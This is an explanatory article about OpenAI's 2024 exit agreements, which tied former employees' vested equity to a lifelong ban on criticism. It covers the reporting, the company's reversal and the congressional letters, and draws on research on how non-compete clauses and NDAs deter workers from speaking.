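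Suppose Hanna signs, sells half her units and then tells a newspaper that OpenAI rushed its safety tests. OpenAI would have to prove a breach to the arbitrator before it could seek to recover its legal costs and the equity she had received under the agreement. Selling some of the units would make her less dependent on the company, but OpenAI might still be able to recover the money from the sale.

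### Ordinary reasons for losing equity

Companies often withhold or take back equity for reasons unrelated to speech. For example, unvested units lapse when an employee leaves, regardless of what she signs.

Companies also recover pay that an executive should not have received. Those listed on American stock exchanges must have a policy for recovering bonuses and share awards based on accounts that later turn out to be wrong, and some extend the policy to fraud or other serious misconduct. These are clawbacks too, but the company is correcting a mistake in the original payment or responding to something the executive did.

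"Bad leaver" terms, which are common in British private companies, come closer to OpenAI's arrangement. They typically require an employee dismissed for gross misconduct to sell back her shares, often for no more than she paid. A "good leaver", such as someone who retires or falls ill, keeps her shares or receives their full value. OpenAI's power to remove a member for cause resembles these terms, but its 60-day rule applied to everyone, regardless of why they left. An engineer who resigned to look after her parents would lose as much by refusing to sign as one who was caught stealing from the company.

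Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law and quoted one by name. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California lawyer, called the threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Vox itself was milder, calling the provision "fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley".

Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" in controlling who could sell shares, but was "far from the only company to act like this". He said private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over repurchases. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell private shares, agreed that companies have wide latitude if the contract provides for it, but warned that treating former staff as opponents damages morale. Two other lawyers, who spoke anonymously, were more troubled by how OpenAI treated people who had joined competitors, and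 one called it "undue pressure".

Benton-Hayes and Brayley were talking about different powers, so both can be right. Threatening to cancel vested equity is unusual, while controlling who may sell private shares is common. An employee who reads in her contract that she could lose her vested shares may object before signing. A clause that lets the company organise share sales looks routine, so she may not think about how the company could use it against her.

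### OpenAI's equity terms after 2024

In June 2024 OpenAI told employees that current and former staff could take part equally in its annual tender offers. It also dropped a provision that some feared would let it force former staff to sell their units, according to CNBC (2024).

Despite the new equality, the next big sale favored current employees. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of equity from about 400 current and former employees. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported that everyone could offer up to $10 million. But eligible holdings came to $2 billion, and if staff offered more than SoftBank would buy, current employees had priority. OpenAI guaranteed current employees the full $10 million and former employees only $2 million. Hanna could have sold her entire holding. Former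 staff who had moved to competitors did better than before, and even the OpenAI veterans who had founded Anthropic appeared to qualify.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. PPUs became ordinary equity, and the cap on what a holder could earn ended. According to the National Law Review, current and former employees together received about 26 per cent of the new company. From January 2026 OpenAI paid staff in restricted stock units.

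The change made the equity more valuable and easier to understand. Employees had sold units for about $430 each in the October 2025 tender offer, and a share had a fair market value of about $483 after the restructuring. A source quoted in Field's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* attributed the rise partly to a reduction in the future profits OpenAI might owe its nonprofit.

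A former employee can still lose ordinary stock to a clawback. A company can make an award of stock units conditional on signing a release, and it can reserve a right to take the shares back. Whether OpenAI has done either depends on its grant agreements, which it has not made public. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* notes that OpenAI's hiring materials mention stock units and options but don't describe a standard award, and it advises employees to check their own documents.

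OpenAI's May 2024 promise not to cancel vested equity still offers some protection. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message to former staff, which referred to "vested units". Those units have since become stock. The promise is most naturally read as covering that stock too, particularly since the company's public statement at the time covered "vested equity" in general. An employee who joined in 2026 would still be safer with the same promise in her grant agreement.

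Staff also start to earn equity sooner. OpenAI cut the minimum time before any equity vests from twelve months to six in April 2025, and that December it told staff it was dropping the minimum, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Despite the headline, equity still vests over time. A new hire who leaves after five months can now keep a little equity instead of none. If OpenAI's new agreements contain a release condition, it would affect people who had worked there for only a few weeks.

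OpenAI continued to control when staff could use their equity. It had let them donate units to charity in 2021 and 2022, which can bring tax benefits, and in early 2024 it told them to expect another round soon. That round did not open until November 2025, about 18 months late by one source's estimate. Former employees could take part, although OpenAI had earlier indicated it would probably limit such rounds to current staff. The deadline was so short, Field reports, that some people struggled to get the financial advice OpenAI itself recommended.

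OpenAI also kept control of tender offers. SmartAsset reports that the rules on who may sell, how much and at what price can still vary between sales. A listing would give shareholders another way to sell, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year. OpenAI had already filed a confidential draft prospectus with the SEC in May. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, the company must publish the filing at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors. Companies normally attach their employee share plans to such filings, so outsiders may then be able to check whether former staff can still lose vested stock.

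## The disclosure of May 2024 and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement, whose terms most departing staff had promised to keep secret. He had joined in 2022 to forecast AI progress, and in 2023 he told Sam Altman that the company should put more time and resources into guarding against the risks. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

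### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo explained his decision on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, after a user called simeon_c proposed that charitable funders reward him for it. He wrote that he still had to respect a confidentiality agreement from when he joined, but had taken on no new obligations when he left. He said he was giving up the money so that he could criticise OpenAI later if he needed to, although he was not sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

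Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, including the equity itself. In June he told the *New York Times* that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, which would leave the family with about $300,000 if he gave it up. TIME put the equity at about $2 million. These are all estimates, because the units had no open market, and Kokotajlo wrote that it was unclear how to value them.

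Some readers found the story hard to believe. One assumed that he meant unvested equity, which people lose whenever they resign, and pointed out that companies usually pay departing employees extra severance for their signature. A correction later added to the comment described OpenAI's equity terms as "unusually brutal".

Kokotajlo believed he had lost his vested equity, but he has since confirmed that he kept it. His case does not show whether OpenAI would have carried out its threat. Employees had 60 days after leaving to sign, so someone who left in April had until at least the end of May, and OpenAI had withdrawn the threat by then.

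### The first report and Altman's apology

In the week of 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned the same week. They had together led the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike's first announcement was "I resigned." Outsiders wondered whether the two had resigned in protest, but hardly any former employees would talk.

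On Friday 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Piper (2024) gave a reason for the silence. She had seen the exit agreement and reported its lifelong ban on criticism and the threat to vested equity. On the same day, Leike explained his departure more fully, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The exit agreement bound nobody until they signed it, so someone who had just left could still speak if willing to risk their equity.

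OpenAI did not comment before the article appeared. Afterwards a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson avoided the question, answering, "This statement reflects reality." OpenAI may never have cancelled anyone's equity, but it had told departing staff that it could.

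Altman apologised on X on Saturday 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and wrote that OpenAI had never used it. He added that he was embarrassed and had not known this was happening, but should have. He also said that the team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him.

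To accept that offer, a former employee had to tell the chief executive that she wanted to be free to criticise his company. A LessWrong reader noticed that Altman had addressed it to people who had signed, which left Kokotajlo's position unclear. Altman said OpenAI would not take equity from people who refused to sign, but under the exit agreement a person who signed and later criticised the company could also lose her equity. His statement that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" suggests that he meant to protect everyone, but a former employee with $2 million at stake would still have wanted that protection in a contract.

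### The dispute over what Altman and Kwon knew

On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published some of the hundreds of pages of documents it had obtained. Altman had signed the agreement of Aestas, the holding company for staff equity, on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on its signature page were his. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter along with Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, who had recently left. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that contained the non-disparagement clause.

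Kwon had told staff, in a message leaked to Vox, that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman had known. They are good evidence that he had the opportunity to know. His signature shows that he approved the Aestas agreement on OpenAI's behalf, and the company would almost certainly have been bound by it even if he had not read it. The signature does not show that he read every page or remembered a particular clause a year later. Chief executives often sign long agreements that lawyers have drafted and summarised for them. This agreement also amended an earlier one, and if Kwon's date is right, the clause may have been in the older text, so Altman might have missed it if he asked only what had changed.

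The wording of the agreement Altman signed also gives his account some support. It made vested units depend on signing a general release and did not mention disparagement, so a person could have read all of it without learning that OpenAI's release contained a lifelong ban on criticism. But Altman apologized for the threat to cancel equity, and the agreement gave OpenAI that power in more than one place. Either he had read and remembered those passages and could not truthfully claim ignorance of the power, or he had approved sweeping powers over his employees' pay without learning what they were.

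Kwon's position is harder to defend. The separation letter stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence, though he may have let the personnel department put his signature on a standard letter without reading it. Even so, by his own account the company had noticed the problem by late April, and exit papers dated 29 April 2024 and signed by Lightcap still contained the old terms. Critics at the time said OpenAI had given an earlier date, February 2024. If so, the company kept using the terms for at least two months after noticing the problem.

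When one former employee refused to sign, someone at OpenAI also understood the terms well enough to stop threatening to cancel their equity and threaten to exclude them from tender offers instead. An overlooked paragraph in an old template does not explain that response. Vox could not establish who had authorised the new threat, so it is stronger evidence against the company than against Altman personally.

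The secrecy clause had kept the terms out of the news for about five years, so Altman might have thought them safe. This weakens the defence, offered by some people, that a shrewd executive would never have relied on terms so certain to cause a scandal. His critics argued more convincingly that anyone who knew departing employees were routinely promising never to criticise OpenAI, with no severance pay in return, had reason to ask why they agreed. That argument works only if Altman knew about the promises, which the Aestas agreement alone cannot prove.

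Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, and whether his public statements contradicted his signature. The company did not directly answer the first question and did not respond to the second. Kwon apologised for the distress and said OpenAI had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible. Drafts of the agreement and the lawyers' messages to Altman would be much better evidence of what he knew than a signature page. His candour was already in question, because the board that briefly fired him in November 2023 had accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it.

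### The terms of the reversal

On 22 May OpenAI told current staff about a new policy, and the next day it sent a memo to former employees. In the memo, which CNBC saw, the company acknowledged that it might have told the recipient she had to sign a release with a non-disparagement provision to keep her vested units. It said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not she had signed. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms, or non-solicitation terms, which typically bar former employees from recruiting old colleagues.

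OpenAI also said in a public statement that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

The memo clearly improved on Altman's apology. Former staff no longer had to approach him individually, and Bloomberg understood the promise about equity to cover both people who spoke out and people who had refused to sign. The benefit to each person depended on what they had signed.

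| Former employee | Her vested equity | Her freedom to criticise OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signed a one-sided clause | OpenAI promised not to cancel it | OpenAI released her |
| Signed a mutual clause | OpenAI promised not to cancel it | She remained bound |
| Refused to sign | OpenAI promised not to cancel it | No exit agreement had ever bound her |
| Left after the change | OpenAI promised not to cancel it | The standard papers no longer contained the clause |

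OpenAI did not explain the exception for mutual clauses. One argument for it is that neither side should be able to abandon its own promise while holding the other to theirs. OpenAI could have addressed that concern by releasing employees while keeping its own promise, or by letting each person choose. The exception may also have covered some of the best-informed critics, because founders and senior executives are more likely than engineers to have the bargaining power for a mutual clause, and they know more about how the company makes decisions. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees but did not give the number who remained bound.

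The reversal left other parts of the exit agreement in place. Former staff still had to protect confidential information, and the published passages of the memo did not restore the legal claims, including retaliation claims, that people had given up in the release. A former employee who had signed could now publicly criticize how OpenAI had treated her, but she might still be unable to sue over it.

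Some observers doubted that everyone had received the memo. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. Its title refers to the "warrant canary", a notice in which a company states that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If the company later receives one, it removes the notice, so readers can infer what happened without the company breaking the law. Former OpenAI staff could use the same method, since anyone with no non-disparagement obligation can say so and anyone still bound can stay silent.

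Piper replied to the doubters that she was quite confident OpenAI had widely retracted the contract, and that most people who received the email had not commented on it publicly. That seems the likelier explanation, since most people have no reason to announce that they are free to criticise a former employer, particularly if they have no criticism to make. Several did confirm receiving the email. Outsiders still had no list of who had been released, and a person under a mutual agreement with a secrecy term might have been unable to correct a mistaken impression.

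### Tender offers and the letters from Congress

OpenAI's promises in May did not settle who could take part in tender offers. Vox asked whether the company had excluded, or planned to exclude, people who had refused to sign. A spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but did not say whether refusing to sign affected eligibility.

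In late May, a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude current or former employees from tender events "under any circumstances", and if so, which. In the email, which TechBullion quotes, he wrote that he and others needed answers before they could feel safe from retaliation through their equity. By June, the company's standard reply covered what former employees had signed on leaving as well as where they worked.

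OpenAI's new equal-access policy that month set the same sales limit for current and former employees, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The policy did not by itself rule out excluding an individual, because a company can give both groups the same limit and still bar someone it considers troublesome from a sale.

The promise also could not be tested immediately. According to CNBC (2024), OpenAI had held three rounds of sales by then: in mid-2021, in the spring of 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. The next large sale, in which current staff had priority, did not come until December.

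On 22 July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about safety and the treatment of employees. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked him to commit to removing any other terms that could penalise staff for raising concerns in public, such as the power to keep people out of tender offers.

On 1 August, Altman wrote on X that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with provisions that gave it the right, which it had never used, to cancel vested equity. He left out the May announcement's exception for mutual agreements. He also did not mention tender offers, which the senators had specifically asked about.

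On the same day, Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI for copies of its employment and exit agreements, after whistleblowers had complained about them to the SEC. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how the company protected whistleblowers and handled conflicts of interest. They said Altman's public comments did not match the reports about OpenAI's conduct. All of these requests came in letters rather than subpoenas, so the company could decide how fully to answer.

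Later sales did include former staff. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that current and former employees planned to sell shares at a $500 billion valuation. At least some former employees still had trouble selling. Fortune's *'I'm just stuck'* (2026) profiled a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of equity that he considered overvalued. Being unable to sell is not in itself a sign of retaliation, because private companies restrict sales for many reasons. This also makes it hard for a former employee to prove that a company excluded her because of something she said.

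### The former employees' court brief

The dispute over Altman's knowledge came up again in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found. Musk claimed that they had betrayed the company's original nonprofit mission. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing him of using bad-faith tactics to slow down its business. That same week, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge for permission to file an amicus brief, which allows people who are not parties to a case to inform the court. Fortune (2025) reports that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request for them, and that they accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots.

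One former researcher, Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration about the exit agreements. Fortune reports that he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about his knowledge of OpenAI's practices and his involvement in them. A formal statement to a court deserves more weight than an anonymous remark to a journalist, because its author is named and can face consequences for lying. But Markov was by then working at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, and his declaration is one person's account, which the other side has not yet had a chance to question. He could report what Altman had told staff, but whether Altman lied depends on what he knew at the time, and the 2023 signature is ambiguous evidence of that.

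In their brief, the former employees used the episode to challenge Altman's honesty. Musk's case was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the court did not need to decide whether the exit agreements were lawful. Before May 2024, former staff who had signed those agreements would have risked their equity by joining such a brief, because the exemptions for agencies and investigations did not clearly cover volunteering criticism in someone else's lawsuit.

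## How a clause silences people without being enforced

A threat to take away equity can work without being carried out, because if every departing employee signs and keeps quiet, the company has nobody to punish. OpenAI's leaders defended the company in May 2024 by saying that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity. No public evidence contradicts this, but it would also be true if the threat had kept everyone quiet.

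The lack of enforcement also proves little when few people have defied the clause. If ten former OpenAI employees had defied it, each with a 5 per cent risk of losing their equity, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that all ten kept theirs. Hanna, who left OpenAI in early 2024, could hardly have checked whether the company had enforced the clause, because people who had signed had promised to keep the terms secret. She had to rely on what the company told her, which was that she could lose all her equity. Lawyers call it a "chilling effect" when people withhold lawful speech because they fear a penalty.

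### What speaking has to be worth

Hanna's decision can be written as an inequality. She speaks only if

V > p × L + C

Here V is the dollar value she puts on speaking, p is her estimate of the chance that the company will penalise her, L is how much she would lose, and C is what she expects to spend on lawyers. The company's actual record of enforcement affects her decision only if it changes p.

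Hanna has vested units worth $2 million. If she believes that giving a newspaper interview carries a 5 per cent chance of losing them, her expected loss is $100,000. If she also expects to pay a lawyer $40,000, the interview has an expected cost of $140,000, which few people would be willing to pay.

V measures only what speaking is worth to Hanna. Her warning might be worth far more to the public, but the public will not cover her losses. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, make a similar point about contracts in general. An employer and an employee who agree on silence are unlikely to take full account of how it harms people outside the negotiation.

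Most people would find a 5 per cent chance of losing $2 million much worse than a certain loss of $100,000, the expected loss, if the $2 million was most of what they owned. Suppose Hanna has $350,000 in other savings, so that her equity makes up 85 per cent of her wealth, the share Daniel Kokotajlo estimated for his family. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, Hanna would pay about $213,000 to get rid of the 5 per cent risk, more than twice the expected loss.

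She also has to estimate the risk herself. A lawyer who knew this kind of contract might tell her that the company would struggle to win, or that it would probably not dare to try. OpenAI's exit papers lapsed after seven days, which is a short time to find such a lawyer while leaving a job. Without advice, she might put the risk at 15 per cent.

| Hanna's circumstances | What speaking must be worth to her |
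|---|---|
| She sees a 5 per cent risk and ignores legal costs | $100,000 |
| She also expects to spend $40,000 on lawyers | $140,000 |
| She also dislikes large risks | About $253,000 |
| She has no advice and sees a 15 per cent risk | About $624,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a threat the company may never have meant to carry out can outweigh a strong wish to speak.

The deadline also makes Hanna decide before she knows what she might want to say. When she leaves, she may have nothing particular to say. Kokotajlo was unsure what he would want to criticise. She is giving up a right that she may never use, so V is small and signing looks sensible. If she learns two years after signing that a product she worked on is dangerous, V may be very large.

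The inequality also explains why former staff kept asking about tender offers after OpenAI had promised not to cancel their equity. Suppose Hanna thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the company will exclude her from future sales, and that having to wait to sell would cost her $500,000. Her expected loss is again $100,000, even though nobody has threatened to cancel her equity.

### Evidence from terms that courts will not enforce

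A clause that no court would uphold should still change employees' behaviour if they believe it binds them. Economists have tested this with non-compete clauses, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor after leaving. Some US states, including California, refuse to enforce these clauses, but they are still common there. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) also reports that only 10 per cent of employees negotiate over them.

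*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses a 2014 survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force to compare workers with and without a non-compete clause. It reports that workers with a clause changed jobs less often, and that those who did move were more likely to avoid competitors. This was true both in states that enforce the clauses and in states that do not. Workers with a clause got as many job offers as other workers, but they turned down offers from competitors and gave the clause as an important reason.

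*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility*, an earlier draft by Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2018), reports that about 40 per cent of respondents said a non-compete had played a part in their decision to decline a competitor's offer. Those who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to decline because of it. A state's actual willingness to enforce had no relation to whether workers saw their clause as a barrier. Among people who had ever signed a non-compete, 30 per cent said it had influenced at least one decision about changing jobs, and the share rose to 40.7 per cent among those with more than a bachelor's degree.

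Changing the law will do little for workers who never hear of the change. Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to believe non-competes, including their own, are enforceable even when they clearly are not. According to a review of the study on the legal site Jotwell, about 70 per cent of employees in states that do not enforce non-competes thought they were enforceable, compared with about 75 per cent in states that do.

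Surveys cannot fully separate the effect of a clause from the kind of person who signs one, and some respondents may have blamed the clause for a choice they would have made anyway. *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) avoided this problem by assigning clauses at random. The researchers worked with a finance firm to make about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters. One group's contracts had no non-compete, a second group's had one on page seven, where the firm had previously put it, and a third group's had it on page one with a separate signature. The clause barred work for competitors for six months, and the researchers required that the firm never enforce it.

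Half of the recruiters who opened a contract with the clause on page seven spent at most 2.6 seconds on that page. A competing firm later offered work to those who had signed, and at first the clause made no detectable difference to how many accepted. About four weeks after that offer, the original firm reminded the recruiters of their obligations. After the reminder, moves to the competitor were 36 per cent lower among people who had signed the prominent clause and 52 per cent lower among those who had signed the one on page seven. The clause also deterred people in states where it was void.

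At the end of the experiment, the firm released some recruiters from the clause early, again at random. They were 20 per cent more likely to apply for a job at a competitor than those still bound by it. Nobody had enforced the clause against either group, so the release could only have removed a worry or a sense of obligation. Some people keep a promise because they made it, whether or not a court would enforce it, and the inequality leaves out this motive. The result also helps explain why Google DeepMind staff wanted the company to delete a clause it had already promised not to use against people who leave.

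Reminders matter in OpenAI's case too. In the 2018 draft, Starr and colleagues found that people whose employer had reminded them of their non-compete were 39 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. OpenAI's representative reminded one departing employee that not signing could affect her equity, and far more money was at stake than in a freelancer's contract. Sending a reminder takes little effort. Sockin and colleagues quote an employment adviser who recommends sending a worker who has posted a bad review a "strong letter" with a copy of the agreement. In the adviser's experience, the worker may then take the review down.

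The experiment also tested the common argument that companies need broad restrictions to protect their secrets. Every contract contained a confidentiality clause, and the researchers could see whether recruiters passed the first firm's confidential material to the competitor. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that removing the non-compete led to more leaks. The material was job applicants' résumés, which are much less valuable than an AI company's technical secrets. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that a company needs a ban on criticism as well as a confidentiality clause to protect its secrets.

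### From changing jobs to criticising an employer

A former employee who criticises a company usually gains nothing by it, whereas a worker who joins a competitor usually gains something, often a higher salary. V is therefore likely to be smaller for the critic, and the same fear should deter her more easily. But she can sometimes criticise anonymously, while a new employer is hard to hide. Because of these differences, studies of what workers disclose are more relevant here than studies of job changes.

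Sockin and colleagues recount the case of Pariss Athena, who described on a podcast the racism she had experienced as an intern at a large technology company. Almost as soon as the episode appeared, she asked the host to take it down. She had forgotten that she had signed an NDA, and she feared legal action.

To measure such effects more widely, the researchers studied laws that took effect in California and New Jersey in 2019 and in Illinois in 2020. The laws barred employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. The researchers counted non-disparagement agreements as NDAs. They compared how reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers, changed after the laws took effect in industries that use many NDAs and in industries that use fewer. They then compared these changes with those in other states.

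The final results, published in a scientific journal in 2026, showed that average ratings fell by about 6 per cent, mostly at companies that already had low ratings, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. Workers wrote about 8 per cent more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros", which suggests that they had been holding back complaints in particular. They also became less likely to conceal details about themselves, such as their job title (about 20 per cent less likely in the 2022 version).

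These figures probably overstate the effect of the clauses alone. All three laws also banned retaliation against workers who spoke out, so workers had another reason to feel safer. The 2022 version attributes 20 to 30 per cent of the effect on ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs around the time the laws passed. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein had a similar but temporary effect more than a year earlier, without any change in the law.

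Newspaper articles are closer still to public criticism. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) used the same three laws to study press coverage of 2,293 listed American companies between 2018 and 2021. Companies headquartered in those states had roughly one more article a year than expected without the laws (about 0.24 per quarter, compared with an average of about four). The extra coverage was mostly negative and concerned matters such as legal disputes and crime, while financial coverage did not change. Journalists also cited employees or anonymous sources more often. Since the laws did not affect trade secrets or business plans, this is the pattern one would expect if employees had started to talk about misconduct.

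The increase came from companies with large workforces. Holstead and colleagues suggest that a big company finds it harder to work out who has talked, which means a lower p in Hanna's inequality. An AI company may employ thousands of people, but perhaps only a dozen know the results of a particular safety test, so even an anonymous critic could be easy to identify.

In some ways, AI researchers have more to fear than the workers in these studies. They often have much more money at stake, and the state laws covered unlawful conduct, while many worries about AI involve legal conduct. But AI researchers can also afford good lawyers, and other employers want to hire them. None of the studies followed people who had to choose between vested equity and public criticism. The studies give good reason to think that OpenAI's terms kept some people quiet, but no basis for estimating how many.

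### When outsiders do not know about the clause

A secret clause also misleads outsiders about what silence means. Suppose a journalist who does not know about the clause thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI company is careless about safety. Ten employees have recently left, and none has complained in public. She assumes that each would have had a 20 per cent chance of doing so if the company were careless, and no chance if it were careful. All ten would stay silent at a careless company only about 11 per cent of the time, so she lowers her estimate that this one is careless to about 10 per cent.

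Now suppose all ten had signed a lifelong ban on criticism. They would have been silent either way, so their silence is not evidence and her estimate should have stayed at 50 per cent. She can correct for the ban if she knows about it, but if it is secret, she becomes confident for no good reason and may drop the story.

Colleagues and directors can make the same mistake. An employee who sees three friends leave with polite farewell posts may conclude that her doubts are unusual. A director who wants to know why safety researchers are resigning may have only management's explanation. OpenAI's release barred former employees who signed it from disparaging the company to "any third party", and they might well have wondered whether that included directors.

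Silence can also hurt a company that has nothing to hide, because outsiders may suspect something worse than the truth. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, "speculation filled the void", Kelsey Piper wrote in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Some people wondered whether OpenAI had forced the two out or was working on a secret and dangerous project.

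When bad employers can suppress complaints, good employers also suffer, because job seekers have trouble telling the two apart. Sockin and colleagues found that ratings within local labour markets spread out after the three laws passed, though these results were noisy. AI companies had the same problem in mid-2024. Once people knew that OpenAI had used a secret clause, they could no longer take silence from Anthropic's former staff, even those who had signed nothing, as a good sign.

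Employers that can hide problems may also have less reason to fix them. In *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that after states limited the use of NDAs to suppress discussion of workplace problems, workplace safety and other working conditions improved, and companies filled vacancies more quickly. The paper is an early draft, and the workplace safety it studies has little to do with the dangers of AI models, but the incentive could be similar.

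### Resigning without giving a reason

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. When someone leaves, managers can tell that the person is dissatisfied, but often not why. They can learn what is wrong from complaints, but they find complaints easier to ignore if nobody ever leaves.

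A resignation with a public explanation combines exit and voice. Kokotajlo raised his concerns inside OpenAI before he left, and because he had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, he could still voice them publicly afterwards. A colleague who resigned for the same reason but signed would have looked like any other engineer changing jobs, if the news covered the departure at all. AI researchers move between companies so often that outsiders can learn very little from a departure alone.

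The company loses information too. After the state laws took effect, Glassdoor reviewers wrote 6 per cent more in the section for advice to management, according to the Upjohn Institute. Some workers had apparently been withholding suggestions from their employers. If an AI company's former safety staff do the same, its managers may learn of a weakness in their testing only after it has caused harm.

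Vested equity complicates Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, because someone who leaves the company but still owns part of it has not fully exited. She depends on its managers for the next chance to sell, and she loses money if the company does badly.

### Other reasons for keeping quiet

That financial interest would discourage criticism even without a clause. If Hanna's interview lowered the price of OpenAI's equity by 1 per cent, her own holding would lose $20,000. Her former colleagues would lose money too, and some of them are probably her friends. She may feel loyal to a team she worked with for years, or believe the company is still more careful than its competitors. She may hope to return, or to work for a firm that is wary of public critics. She may also have seen dismissals that frightened her colleagues. Or perhaps she was content there and has nothing to report.

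In May 2024, OpenAI released most former staff from the ban on criticism. This provides a rough test of these explanations, because their friendships, careers and holdings stayed the same. Most still said nothing in public, so for many the clause was probably not the main reason for their silence, although some may still have feared exclusion from tender offers. Others did speak, including the twelve who asked to file a court brief against the company in 2025, but nobody can know how many of them would have done so under the old terms.

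The statements people made once they could speak are some evidence of whether they had anything to report. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a *New York Times* account of the group that went public in June 2024. Its members accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first, and Kokotajlo said the company was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI. These charges are serious but general. The group may have known of no hidden scandal, or its members may have withheld details because their confidentiality clauses were still in force.

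The Glassdoor study addresses the rival explanations better than any single company's history can. Workers in three states complained more when the laws changed, although they had not suddenly become less loyal or lost their friends. The average change was modest, however. Similarly, about two-thirds of respondents to the non-compete survey who had ever signed a clause said it had never affected a decision about changing jobs.

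Loyalty or friendship can combine with the clause to keep a former employee silent, because they make speaking less worthwhile to her while the clause raises its cost. A former employee who is fond of her colleagues but moderately worried about a product might speak if it cost her nothing, but stay silent if it put $2 million at risk. Someone who believes the company endangers the world may speak anyway. A clause like OpenAI's is therefore most likely to silence moderate critics, so the public hears mainly from people whose views are easy to dismiss as extreme.

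## The "right to warn" letter and the argument over it

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce its ban on criticism, thirteen people published an open letter asking the whole AI industry to go further, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Daniel Kokotajlo. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still employed at either company. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

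Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, who had worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who want to raise concerns from inside AI companies. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who later filed the former employees' court brief, approached Kokotajlo after Vox's report and represented the group for free.

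### What the signatories asked for

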